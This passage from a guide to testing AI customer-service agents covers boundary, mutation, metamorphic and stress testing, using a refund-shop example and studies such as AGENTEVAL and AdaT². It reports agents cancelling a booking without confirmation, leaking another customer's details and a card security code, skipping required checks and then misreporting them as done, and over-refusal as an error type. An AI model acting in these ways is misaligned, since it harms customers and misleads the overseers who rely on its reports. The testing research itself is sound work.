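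Vague wording calls for two comparisons. The first keeps the customer's message the same and changes the shop's record. If a customer writes that the kettle came "about a month ago", the agent should pay if the record shows day 28 and refuse if it shows day 33. The second keeps the record at day 28 and changes the message. The agent should pay whether the customer writes "about a month ago", "recently" or "ages ago". If the customer bought two kettles and only one is still within the limit, the agent has to ask which one the customer is returning.

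Rules can also conflict. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must immediately tell anyone with an overheating appliance to unplug it. If a customer's kettle is smoking, this rule requires advice at once, but the identity rule requires a check before anything else. Testers should ask whoever owns the rules which one takes priority, rather than deciding themselves, and then test each rule alone and both together. The eleven tests above raise a similar question about whether a manager who can approve 200.01 dollars can also approve it on day 31.

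When a request is close to the limit of what the rules allow, an agent can wrongly refuse it or wrongly help. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) found that which error was more common depended on the policy and the data. With a basic policy prompt, the model mostly erred by flagging harmless items in collections of hate speech and unfair contract terms, but by missing subtle violations in a third collection. The refund shop should therefore test pairs of similar requests, one that the agent should answer and one that it should refuse. "What happens if I'm a day late?" is an ordinary question, and treating it as attempted fraud would offend an honest customer. "Which delivery date should I give you so that it counts?" looks similar but should be refused. The shop should report the two error rates separately, because an agent can improve either one just by refusing more or less often.

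### When people disagree about the right answer

A quick way to find an unclear rule is to give the same cases to several staff members and have each write down, without consulting the others, what the agent should do. If they agree on the date cases but disagree on the identity cases, the identity rule probably needs rewriting, because a careless grader would disagree with the others on both kinds.

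Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who guess will often match. Statisticians use kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If two staff members agree on 70% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4.

*STELLAR*, a study of automated testing by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), measured this by having ten people from the carmaker BMW rate 30 answers from a navigation assistant. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the answer was relevant and 0.69 for whether it offered a next step, but only 0.43 for whether it was direct enough. The study attributes the low figure to the criterion being subjective. More tests wouldn't help with a criterion like this, because nobody has defined where its boundary lies.

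Having a model apply the rules can also reveal which ones are unclear. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 applications against 36 rules. It marked two rules for manual review, one of which had unclear requirements for capital and cash flow. Until the refund shop clarifies an unclear rule, the tests can reasonably require the agent to hand over to staff any case the rule doesn't settle.

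### Searching for boundaries that no rule mentions

The method so far finds only boundaries that somebody wrote down, but programs also have boundaries that nobody intended. In *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020) distinguished expected boundaries, which follow from the specification, from the actual boundaries in the running program. They proposed boundary value exploration, a set of techniques for finding the actual boundaries so that testers can check whether they match the expected ones. Their example was the date library of the programming language Julia, whose stated latest date is in the year 252,522,163,911,149. The library accepted later dates, and for one of them it returned 28 as the day of the month when they had entered 31.

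The idea is to look for two inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. For a program P and inputs a and b, the measure is the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs:

ratio = d_out(P(a), P(b)) ÷ d_in(a, b)

Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022) built a tool around this ratio, AutoBVA, and described it in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*. They illustrate it with a popular piece of code that turns a number of bytes into readable text. The output distance is simply the difference in length between the two texts:

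| Inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,948 and 99,949 | 99.9 kB and 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB and 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 999,949,999 and 999,950,000 | 999.9 MB and 1.0 GB | 2 | 1 | 2 |

AutoBVA picks starting points from across the range of inputs and then searches near each one. The simpler of its two search strategies adds or subtracts 1 and records any change in the output. The other takes larger and larger steps in one direction until it crosses a boundary, then narrows the gap between the inputs on either side until they are neighbors. The tool then groups similar pairs so that a person needs to look at only a few.

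The researchers tried it on four small programs without giving it a specification. For the byte converter, it found 58 pairs. They judged 21 of these to be expected boundaries and four to be unexpected ones that a tester would want to know about. The other 33 were repetitive changes among negative numbers. A program that classifies body weight jumped from "underweight" to "severely obese" when the weight of a person one centimeter tall went from 0 to 1 kilogram. On the date library, the step-and-narrow strategy found an average of 7.5 of the 11 groups of boundaries in ten minutes. The simpler strategy found an average of 5.0, although it produced far more pairs.

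A person still has to decide which pairs matter. In *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026), 27 software professionals rated GPT-4.1's explanations of 20 boundary pairs. Of their ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative. One explanation contained an invented claim and received noticeably lower ratings.

All four programs took whole numbers as input. For an agent, the distance between inputs and the distance between outputs are both harder to define. The length of a reply is useless as an output measure, since a refusal can be as long as an approval. The difference in dollars paid works better. For the kettle, the agent pays out $45 on one side of the date limit and $0 on the other. Two requests with identical wording can fall on different sides of a boundary, so the input distance also has to include the state of the order and the conversation.

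### Estimating a rate on each side

AutoBVA also relies on a program giving the same output every time. An agent's output can vary, so the tester has to run each case repeatedly and compare rates. If the refund agent correctly pays in 19 of 20 runs on day 30 but wrongly pays in 3 of 20 on day 31, its accuracy is 95% on day 30 and 85% on day 31.

The same ratio can be calculated from these rates. The probability of payment falls by 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 over one day, so the agent scores 0.80, and a perfect agent would score 1. An agent that always pays scores 0, even though it is right every time on day 30. Testing a few more days on either side would show how sharp the drop is. If the payment rate declines gradually from day 28 to day 34, the agent is treating the limit as approximate, and the shop would do better to have the payment tool enforce it.

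A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. Three payments in 20 runs, for example, are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Running each of the eleven combined tests 20 times already takes 220 conversations, so it makes sense to select the combinations carefully.

### Letting a program search for failures

There are soon too many possible tests to run them all. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features of a message with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. Their method, STELLAR, searches these combinations and concentrates on the kinds where the system does badly.

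It describes each message by its content, its style and its disturbances, such as slang, politeness or missing words. A language model turns each combination of features into a sentence, the system under test answers, and a judge scores the answer. An evolutionary search then keeps the combinations with the worst scores, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats the process, with 20 messages in each generation.

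The researchers tested six language models with malicious requests, and two in-car assistants, one of them from BMW, with navigation requests for restaurants and other places. They compared STELLAR with random selection and with a method that covers all combinations of four features. On average, STELLAR's requests led to failures 2.2 times as often as those of the best alternative in the malicious-request tests and 2.5 times as often in the navigation tests. For GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, 27% of STELLAR's malicious requests and 24% of its navigation requests led to failures.

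Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as a failure. On navigation, an answer failed if its quality score was below 0.75, and directness made up 0.30 of that score. A perfectly relevant answer that scored zero for directness could reach at most 0.70, so it failed for being wordy. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made many mistakes. Its accuracy score (F1) against human ratings on navigation was 0.71. A search for low scores will therefore also find messages whose answers the judge wrongly scored low. The refund shop is in a better position because its search can maximize dollars wrongly paid, which a program can read from the payment records.

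A search can also keep finding variations of the same failure, which are less useful to a shop fixing its agent than a smaller number of different failures. On several weaker models, random selection uncovered more kinds of failure than STELLAR did. In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) rewarded the search for moving away from failures it had already found. Over more than a million tests, this version found fewer failures but more kinds in all five systems.

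### Whether boundary tests beat random ones

The best evidence for boundary tests comes from ordinary software. In *Software Component Testing*, Reid (1997) examined real faults in an aircraft system of about 20,000 lines of code. For each testing technique, Reid worked out all the inputs that would satisfy it and what share of them would expose each fault, so the comparison did not depend on the luck or skill of individual testers.

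Boundary-value analysis had an average probability of 0.79 of detecting a fault, compared with 0.33 for equivalence partitioning, which takes any value from each group. It needed 13.6 tests per component, while partitioning needed 7.6. Eight random tests did as well as partitioning, but it took about 50,000 to match boundary-value analysis. Reid later discovered that errors in the original test set-up had hidden three of the faults, and excluded those faults. The new analysis used only the smallest possible set of tests for each technique and found probabilities of 0.75 for boundary-value analysis and 0.16 for partitioning.

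These results help explain an old dispute. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that dividing inputs into groups adds little over random sampling. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defended partitioning against this criticism. In Reid's data, the groups alone offered little advantage over random tests, and almost all the benefit came from testing at their edges. But Reid studied only one system and did not measure the effort of designing the tests.

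Much of the advantage may not carry over to agents. Boundary tests catch off-by-one mistakes in comparisons that a programmer wrote, but a language model that reads "within 30 days" contains no such line of code. It may handle a request on day 31 correctly, yet grant one on day 50 to a customer who tells a sad story. The failures that Simpson and colleagues found came from how exceptions were nested, which did not involve numerical limits.

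Boundary tests find real faults in agents. Lin and colleagues ran roughly 970 valid boundary tests, and a human expert confirmed a fault in 12 runs. They compared their method with other ways of generating boundary tests but not with randomly chosen requests, so their study can't show whether they found the faults because the tests targeted boundaries.

Random testing also has to change for an agent, because there is no obvious way to draw a random sentence as Reid could draw random numbers. The nearest equivalent is a random sample of real customer messages, which the shop can take from its old complaints. This sample would include few cases on exactly day 31, but many problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. It can also indicate how often the agent will fail in service, which boundary tests cannot do because they deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. The shop should run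 both kinds of test and keep the results separate.

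## Finding the boundaries of an agent whose rules are hidden

The refund shop can write boundary tests from its own rules, but an outside tester can't see the rules. Suppose the shop had rented its agent from a supplier that keeps the instructions and the tools' code secret. The shop could only send messages, read the replies and start new conversations. It would have to discover where the agent ought to stop and check something, and then how to bring a conversation to that point. Workflow boundaries, such as the airline agent's request for confirmation, often come several turns into a conversation, where a single-message test can't reach them.

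Lin and colleagues built a tool called AGENTEVAL for testing agents whose rules are hidden. It interacts with the agent, maps what happened, and uses the map to choose where to test.

### Mapping the agent from its conversations

A language model plays the customer in 12 conversations of up to six turns, where a turn is one customer message and the agent's reply. The first four follow a fixed plan. In one, the customer asks what the agent can do. In two, the customer carries an ordinary request through to the end, and in another, the customer repeats an earlier request to see whether the agent treats it the same way. Before each of the other eight, a planning model reads the conversations so far and picks something they have not covered well for the next one to cover.

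In one airline conversation, the customer asks to cancel booking Z7GOZK. The agent looks it up, says it qualifies for cancellation, and asks whether to go ahead. The customer says yes, and the agent reports the cancellation. In another conversation, the customer picks a booking that doesn't qualify, and the agent refuses and explains the policy.

A language model then labels each turn with what the customer did and what the agent did. Replies that differ only in wording, such as three ways of asking for a reservation code, get the same label. From the labels, an ordinary program builds a graph. Each kind of agent activity becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if one activity directly followed the other in some conversation. The arrow also records what the customer did in between. In simplified form, the cancellation part looks like this:

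| Agent's activity | Customer's action | Agent's next activity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which booking to cancel | Names one that qualifies | Asks for confirmation |
| Asks which booking to cancel | Names one that doesn't qualify | Refuses and explains the policy |
| Asks for confirmation | Says yes | Reports the cancellation |

One complete airline graph, with 46 activities and 54 arrows, describes only what the agent did with a cooperative customer. In every conversation the cancellation came after the customer said yes, but the graph can't show whether the agent would have cancelled without that confirmation.

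### Changing one customer action

AGENTEVAL goes through the nodes a few at a time and has a language model write tests for them, up to 50 per agent. If a test needs earlier turns, it first replays the customer's messages that led to the node. Then it changes one action. For example, the customer might say "yes, cancel it" at the confirmation node before the agent has asked, or insist on cancelling after the agent refuses.

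Each test lists what the agent must do to pass and what would count as a failure. A language model plays the customer in a fresh session and adapts its messages to the agent's replies. A separate language model then judges the conversation as pass, fail or inconclusive. The verdict is inconclusive if, for instance, the conversation never reached the point being tested.

The tool also writes up to 50 functional tests, which replay ordinary successful requests without the change. The tests include the prices and other values that the agent stated during the exploration, so a later release that quotes a different price will fail.

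### What the tests found in four agents

Lin and colleagues tried AGENTEVAL on the airline, shop, telecom and banking agents of the third version of τ-bench, all running on the same DeepSeek model, and repeated everything five times. To score the tool, they gave another language model, the auditor, access to the source code, policy, database and tool calls, all of which were hidden from the tester. The auditor rejected faulty tests, counted the different boundaries the rest covered, and checked the judge's verdicts.

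On average, 89% to 98% of an agent's boundary tests were valid. They covered 46.0 distinct boundaries in the airline, 42.6 in the shop, 42.4 in the bank and 38.8 in telecom. The judge marked 3% to 7% of correct runs as failures. Exploring an agent and running its boundary tests took less than two hours.

Some of the faults were serious. In one test, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. The shop's agent refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID, city, state and ZIP code. When a bank customer gave the wrong details to activate a replacement card, the bank's agent supplied the correct ones, including the security code.

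But the auditor's count of faults was unreliable. Over the five repetitions, it labeled 81 boundary runs as real faults. The researchers compared each with the policy and the tool calls, and confirmed 43. If the other 38 were all false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate would roughly double, to about 0.09.

When real faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. The published averages imply that the judge marked about 115 valid boundary runs as failures, and a developer who investigated them all would have found a real fault in only slightly more than a third.

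The functional tests did just as well. The researchers confirmed 43 faulty runs there too, out of 69 the auditor had labeled. In one faulty run, the shop's agent gave a price difference as $7.01 when it was $8.01. Several runs may show the same fault, so these figures don't count distinct faults. Still, they don't justify testing only boundaries and skipping ordinary requests.

### Whether the map helps

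Lin and colleagues compared AGENTEVAL with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests from the same kind of exploratory conversations. Averaged over the four agents, the results were:

| What the test writer received | Distinct boundaries per agent | Confirmed faulty runs per repetition, all agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 37.5 | 6.4 |
| Conversations and a random turn to change | 31.8 | 7.8 |
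| Conversations and a summary of the graph | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, with each node as a target (AGENTEVAL) | 42.5 | 8.6 |

Giving the writer a summary of the graph helped little by itself. Requiring tests at each node in turn found between 2.0 and 7.0 more boundaries per agent than the summary alone.

Some of these gains are too small to trust. AGENTEVAL covered 9.6 more boundaries than the conversations-only version in the airline domain, where the two versions had standard deviations of 6.2 and 3.8 between repetitions. In telecom it covered only 0.6 more, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 5.8, so that gain is no evidence of a difference.

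Covering more boundaries also didn't reliably expose more faults. Changing a random turn covered the fewest boundaries in every domain, yet it led to more confirmed faulty runs per repetition than AGENTEVAL in the airline domain (2.4 against 1.8) and in banking (2.6 against 2.4). In the shop domain it found none, while AGENTEVAL averaged 1.2. There were too few faults to tell which method finds the most. If a supplier reports that its tests cover 46 boundaries, this is useful evidence that the tests are varied, but it doesn't show that they catch mistakes.

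### Planting faults to check the tests

A more direct way to check a set of tests is to introduce faults on purpose and see whether the tests detect them. Lin and colleagues first edited one reply in a recorded conversation so that the agent stated a wrong value or skipped a check. The judge detected 74.3 of 89 altered conversations on average. Then they altered the agents themselves, by changing a rule in the instructions or making a tool return or store wrong data. The tests detected 28 of 32 rule faults and 17 of 29 tool faults.

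Tool faults were hardest to catch in the shop, at 3.4 of 8. The agent often worked out the correct value from the context, and the judge passed it. Sometimes the agent noticed the bad result and transferred the customer to a person, as its policy required, and the judge returned "inconclusive". The agent coped well in both cases, but the shop would still want to know its tool was broken.

These detection rates are inflated, because the researchers planted each fault in a rule or tool that an existing test used, and only where it could show in the conversation. *AdaT²*, a follow-up study by Lin and colleagues, rewrote eight rules in each of two agents, including some that AGENTEVAL's tests barely touched. AGENTEVAL caught five of the eight faults in the airline agent and two of the eight in the shop agent, compared with 6.4 and 7.8 of eight rule faults in the same domains in the first study.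 The second study used different models and a stricter definition of a catch, so the choice of faults may not explain the whole drop. But for one of the missed airline faults, AGENTEVAL had no test of the changed rule.

Software engineers call this technique mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied it in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* to ten systems in which several agents hand customers to one another. They made 1,084 mutants using 14 kinds of change. One of their systems has an agent that answers common questions and another that changes seat bookings. If someone removes the restriction that keeps the first agent from changing seats, customers will still mostly get good answers, so tests of those answers are likely to pass.

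The study compared three ordinary sets of tests: a developer's quick checks, a random selection, and tests of whether the system completes its tasks. The best set scored 0.717 when checking for any change in which tools and agents ran, but only 0.559 when checking for forbidden tool calls. Removed restrictions were the hardest to detect, with scores of 0.19 to 0.28. A fourth set, which exercised every agent, permission, restriction and handover, caught every mutant. That result is close to guaranteed by design, since most of the mutants alter those parts, but it still suggests that developers should write a test for each thing an agent must not do.

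The refund shop can try this in an afternoon by making one change at a time in a copy of its agent. It could change 30 days to 60, delete the identity rule, and make the payment tool send 54 dollars instead of 45. If all the tests still pass after one of these changes, they don't protect the shop from that mistake.

### When the tester has to guess the right answer

A tester who can't read an agent's rules has to guess both what the agent should do and where its boundaries are. In the follow-up study, between 22% and 36% of AGENTEVAL's tests checked for behavior that nothing in the agent's instructions, tool code or documents required. Most of these checked for ordinary good practice, such as asking for a missing value, so an agent that fails one may be clumsy without having broken any rule.

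AdaT² tries to find the hidden rules in the agent's own explanations. When the airline agent refuses to change a reservation because all its flights must have the same cabin class, the tool records that condition and the behavior that should follow. It then varies the test using a catalog of 91 changes, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a proposal. Applying every change to 126 recorded statements would produce 11,466 combinations, so the tool learns during the run which kinds of change tend to produce usable tests and favors those.

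This made AdaT²'s reports of failure more trustworthy. An expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of its 15 failed runs, compared with 6 of 18 for AGENTEVAL. However, the expert had co-written the paper and knew which tool had produced each run. AdaT² also caught all eight planted faults in the airline and four of eight in the shop, although it used more than three times as many tests as AGENTEVAL.

A much simpler method did surprisingly well. The researchers gave a language model the exploratory conversations and asked it to write boundary tests, with no graph, rules or catalog. Its tests caught six of the eight airline faults, one more than AGENTEVAL, but only one of the eight in the shop. A small company could reasonably start with this method. All three methods missed the same four shop faults, including the most worrying one for an agent that pays refunds, a fault in how it verifies who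 the customer is.

Both tools also depend on the agent being mostly right. If the refund agent wrongly tells every customer that the limit is 60 days, AdaT² will record 60 days as the rule and pass the agent for keeping to it. AGENTEVAL's functional tests have the same weakness, because they treat the values the agent stated during exploration as correct. Such tests can show that an agent contradicts itself or has changed since the last release. To find a rule the agent consistently gets wrong, the tester needs another source, such as the shop's published terms of sale.

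### Faults that never appear in the chat

A tester who reads only the messages cannot detect that the agent promised 45 dollars but the payment tool sent 54. Lin and colleagues therefore left such faults out of their experiments.

Skipped checks can be just as invisible. *PolicyGuide* (2026) measured near misses, in which an agent changes a record without first looking up something that the policy requires, yet the task still ends correctly. An agent with a standard design skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of the changes in successful airline runs and 47.6% of those in successful shop runs. The required lookups came from a list derived from the policy, so errors in that list would affect the figures. A tester chatting with the refund agent would notice if it never asked for a postcode, but not if it asked and never compared the answer with the account.

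Testers need an agent's records to establish what it did, because its own account can be wrong. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long rule documents, describes agents that skipped a check and carried on as if it had succeeded. It found that the agent's own account was the least reliable part of the trace.

Testers with the full trace can catch these omissions, but they will also collect trivial ones. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that takes rules from an agent's prompt and checks each trace against them. It found violations in runs with perfect benchmark scores. In 449 of 723 instances in a Claude model's traces, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In 11, it did arithmetic itself instead of using the calculator tool. No customer would care about the first kind, and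 the second matters only when the sum is wrong, so someone has to sort the violations by importance before counting them.

### Testers that read the instructions or the code

Other tools start from the agent's internals. IntellAgent, by Levi and Kadar (2025), takes the rules from the agent's instructions and arranges them in a graph. It uses the graph to generate realistic situations, which a simulated user then plays out with the agent.

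*Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) describes a tool that reads an agent's code, interviews the developer one question at a time, and searches the literature for problems in similar systems. It then lists likely weaknesses, and the developer can correct the list. For each weakness, the tool holds a series of conversations with the agent, raising or lowering the difficulty on a scale from 1 to 10. The first conversation has a difficulty of 5.5, and if a judge gives the agent 7.5 out of 10, the next has a difficulty of about 6.9.

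The tool was compared with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and an agent that writes encyclopedia articles. The tool took 20 to 30 minutes, while the annotators took ten days. Five annotators complained about the travel planner's tone, but the tool did not report any problem with it.

Komoravolu and Mrini report that their tool found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did, but their results for the travel planner support a weaker claim. The tool examined five kinds of weakness that no annotator had mentioned. The planner scored above 8 out of 10 on four of them, so those four don't count as additional failures. When the researchers removed the code analysis and the literature search together, the tool's scores varied more and its list of weaknesses became more generic. This comparison doesn't show how much the code analysis contributed on its own.

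For a company testing its own agent, the written rules are the better starting point because they give the expected answers. The company can grade each run from the database and the tool calls. The refund shop is testing its own agent, so it doesn't need to infer the 30-day limit from conversations.

Testing through the chat suits a buyer, an outside auditor, or anyone whose supplier keeps the rules secret. The tester should still ask for a copy of the agent with invented customers and a way to restore the database between runs. AGENTEVAL and AdaT² both require this setup, and without it a test of the confirmation step might cancel a real passenger's flight. If the supplier also agrees to show the final state of the database after each run, the tester can catch wrong payments without seeing the agent's instructions.

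Exploratory conversations can also help a company that knows its own rules, because the model may follow others that nobody wrote. In an example from the *AdaT²* study, an airline agent may refuse to book a flight for a past date although its policy doesn't mention this. That refusal is harmless, but a refund agent that refused opened boxes without a rule against them would lose the shop customers, and no test written from the three rules would reveal the problem.

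## Stress tests that vary the request, the length of the conversation and the load

A boundary test makes a small change that should alter what the agent does, while most stress tests make the job harder without changing the correct result. If a customer describes a birthday party at length before mentioning the kettle, the correct refund is still 45 dollars. The shop wants to know how much harder the job can get before its agent makes mistakes.

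### Raising one kind of stress in steps

The tester starts with a baseline, which is the agent's result on a fixed set of tasks under normal conditions. The shop also decides in advance what result it will accept. Suppose the agent gets 96% of outcomes right at baseline and the shop will accept 90%. The tester then picks one kind of stress, such as irrelevant facts in the customer's message, and increases it while leaving everything else alone. The results might look like this:

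| Irrelevant facts in the message | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 96% | 95% | 91% | 82% |

The agent drops below the accepted level somewhere between five and ten facts. The tester could narrow this down by trying seven or eight, but it makes sense to check first whether customers ever include that many. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) took its types of disturbance from logs of real conversations with agents. These types include vague instructions, irrelevant details, contradictions between messages and drifting to another topic. The refund shop can look for the same problems in its old complaints and set its highest step slightly above the worst case it finds.

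The tester should combine stresses only after measuring each one alone. Suppose irrelevant facts alone reduce the success rate from 96% to 90%, and a long conversation alone reduces it to 88%. If each stress removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, the two together would give a success rate of 96% × (90 ÷ 96) × (88 ÷ 96) = 82.5%. A measured rate of 70% would mean that each stress does more harm when the other is present, which separate tests can't show.

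### Changes that should leave the outcome the same

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the results of related runs should compare. The idea dates from the 1990s and helps when nobody knows the right output. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same answer for x and −x, so a tester can catch some mistakes without knowing any squares. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example for a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling shouldn't change the label.

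For longer answers, the tester has to decide what counts as the same result. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) reworded 19 science problems in several ways and used a program to score how similar each solution's wording was to a reference solution. An answer counted as stable if rewording the problem changed its score by less than 0.05. The most stable of the seven models passed this test 79.6% of the time, but its average similarity to the reference was only 0.51. Another model averaged 0.67 and was stable half the time. Similarity of wording would be a poor measure for the refund agent, because "I have refunded 45 dollars" and "I have refunded 54 dollars" are almost the same text. The researchers also ran each problem again unchanged, which is well worth copying because it shows how much the result varies by chance.

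*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compares final states instead. Gupta defines an action metamorphic relation as a change to the request and a statement of how the final states for the original and changed requests should relate, usually that they should be equivalent. The agent may word its replies differently or call its tools in another order, as long as the same amount reaches the same card.

For the refund agent, the tester could start with a customer who gives an email address and postcode and asks for a refund for a kettle. These changes should all end with 45 dollars on the same card:

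| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "I want my money back" instead of "I'd like a refund" |
| Reordered details | The postcode comes first and the request last |
| Irrelevant facts | The kettle was a present for a sister who has since moved |
| Correction halfway | The customer asks about a toaster, then writes "sorry, I meant the kettle" |

The correction has to come before the agent pays for the toaster, because once the money is spent, the agent has a different problem to solve.

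In Gupta's formula, the relation holds if the grader gives both runs the same verdict, so it also holds when both fail. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that in about 27% of 561,267 tests on three older models, the relation held although the answer to the original question was wrong. The shop knows the right outcome for its tasks, so it should require both runs to reach that outcome. The relations still save work, because one task with a known answer yields a dozen tests with the same answer.

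### Rewordings that change the task

Language models can produce hundreds of rewordings of a request, but some will change the task. If "refund" becomes "credit", the customer may be asking for store credit. A shortened message may lose the postcode, so the agent should ask for it rather than pay. A typing error can turn order 4417 into order 4471, which belongs to somebody else. An agent that handles any of these correctly will fail a test that still expects a 45-dollar refund to the card.

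Tests that reword a request often report failures that aren't real. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that only 62% of 967 apparent failures proved real when checked by hand. The most frequent cause of false alarms was a rewording that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, the step that adds misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?" Running the test again doesn't expose such mistakes. Of the false alarms caused by bad rewordings, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

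The rewordings therefore need checking before the agent receives them. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to check that each change affected only one source of information, kept the goal and left at least one way to succeed. They regenerated any change that failed. When they deliberately removed a necessary fact, they also changed the test so that the agent had to ask for the fact and a simulated user then supplied it. The refund shop has few enough tasks for a person to read every reworded message and write down what the agent should do. If the correct action differs from the one for the original message, the reworded message may still make a good boundary test.

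### ReliabilityBench and its surface

Gupta combines three kinds of difficulty in one function, the reliability surface R(k, ε, λ). Here k is the number of runs of the same task that must all succeed, ε is the strength of the rewording, and λ is the rate of tool faults. For example, R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the probability that an agent completes a task in both of two attempts when the request is slightly reworded and 15 to 20% of tool calls fail. Testers can look for the combinations at which R drops below the accepted level.

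Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs, one of which also reflected on its failures. Each design ran every task twice at each combination of three strengths of rewording and two fault rates, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared kinds of faults, bringing the total to 1,280.

Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with the strongest rewording. Half of the runs at each strength also had tool faults, so even the 96.9% isn't a fault-free baseline. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so faulty rewordings of two tasks could explain the whole drop.

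Another difficulty is that the scale for ε combines different kinds of change. At 0.1, the changes are synonyms, date formats and the order of details. At 0.2, Gupta adds irrelevant facts, corrections and paraphrases together, so a lower score doesn't show which of them the agent can't handle. A shop that wants to fix its agent should give each kind of change its own scale.

Gupta also reports that the single-run success rate overestimates reliability by 20 to 40%, but the results don't support this. The largest gap is in travel and shopping, where agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and 75.0% of pairs, so the single-run rate was 12.5 points, or about 17%, higher. A single failure in four tasks run twice would produce these percentages. The values on the surface are also inconsistent with the number of runs. They fall from 96.88% under the easiest conditions to 84.0% under the hardest,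 but 20 tasks and two designs give 40 pairs of runs per point, so every value should be a multiple of 2.5%.

The figures come from two runs per setting on models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about a current agent. The surface is still a useful plan for a test, and a shop could add conversation length as another dimension.

### What current models lose

Xu and colleagues tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon has long tasks across several software applications. The researchers altered four sources of information: the user's request, written procedures, earlier context and the descriptions of the tools. In each source, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or replaced something with false information, for a total of twelve kinds of change.

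Every model did worse on both benchmarks. On average they lost 21.8% of their normal score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Normal scores were a poor guide to the loss:

| Model, on APEX-Agents | Normal score | Score with changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 |

A buyer who looked only at normal scores would have chosen the model whose score fell the most. Smaller differences are less certain, because the researchers used 25 tasks per benchmark and ran each version once. A normal score of 16 on Toolathlon, for example, means four solved tasks.

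On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change. On APEX-Agents, several changes to procedures and several kinds of irrelevant material did similar damage. Rabanser and colleagues found that leading models mostly cope with unusual wording in airline requests, so the refund shop should probably spend more effort testing incomplete requests than oddly worded ones.

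Success rates also don't show how much text a model uses to complete a task. When one model, Hunyuan-3-High, succeeded despite the changes, it used 73% more text on average than in a normal success. The median hardly changed, so a few runs that used far more text caused the increase. Testers should therefore record the highest text use as well as the typical amount.

### Spreading the same task over several turns

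Customers rarely put everything into their first message. To measure how this affects language models, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt.

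Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received a request in pieces over a conversation than when they received the same information all at once. GPT-4.1 produced the right tool calls for 94.7% of complete requests and 62.9% of split ones. To check that the splitting hadn't changed the tasks, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. Scores stayed at 95.1% of the original level, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over a conversation.

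The researchers ran each task ten times, which let them separate good runs from bad ones. The models' best results, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early and then build on it even when later messages contradicted it. A refund agent that does this might promise an amount before looking up the order.

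Newer models still show the effect, though the best show less of it. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, while the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on programming. Removing an agent's old replies might therefore help with refunds, but the agent would lose track of what it had promised the customer.

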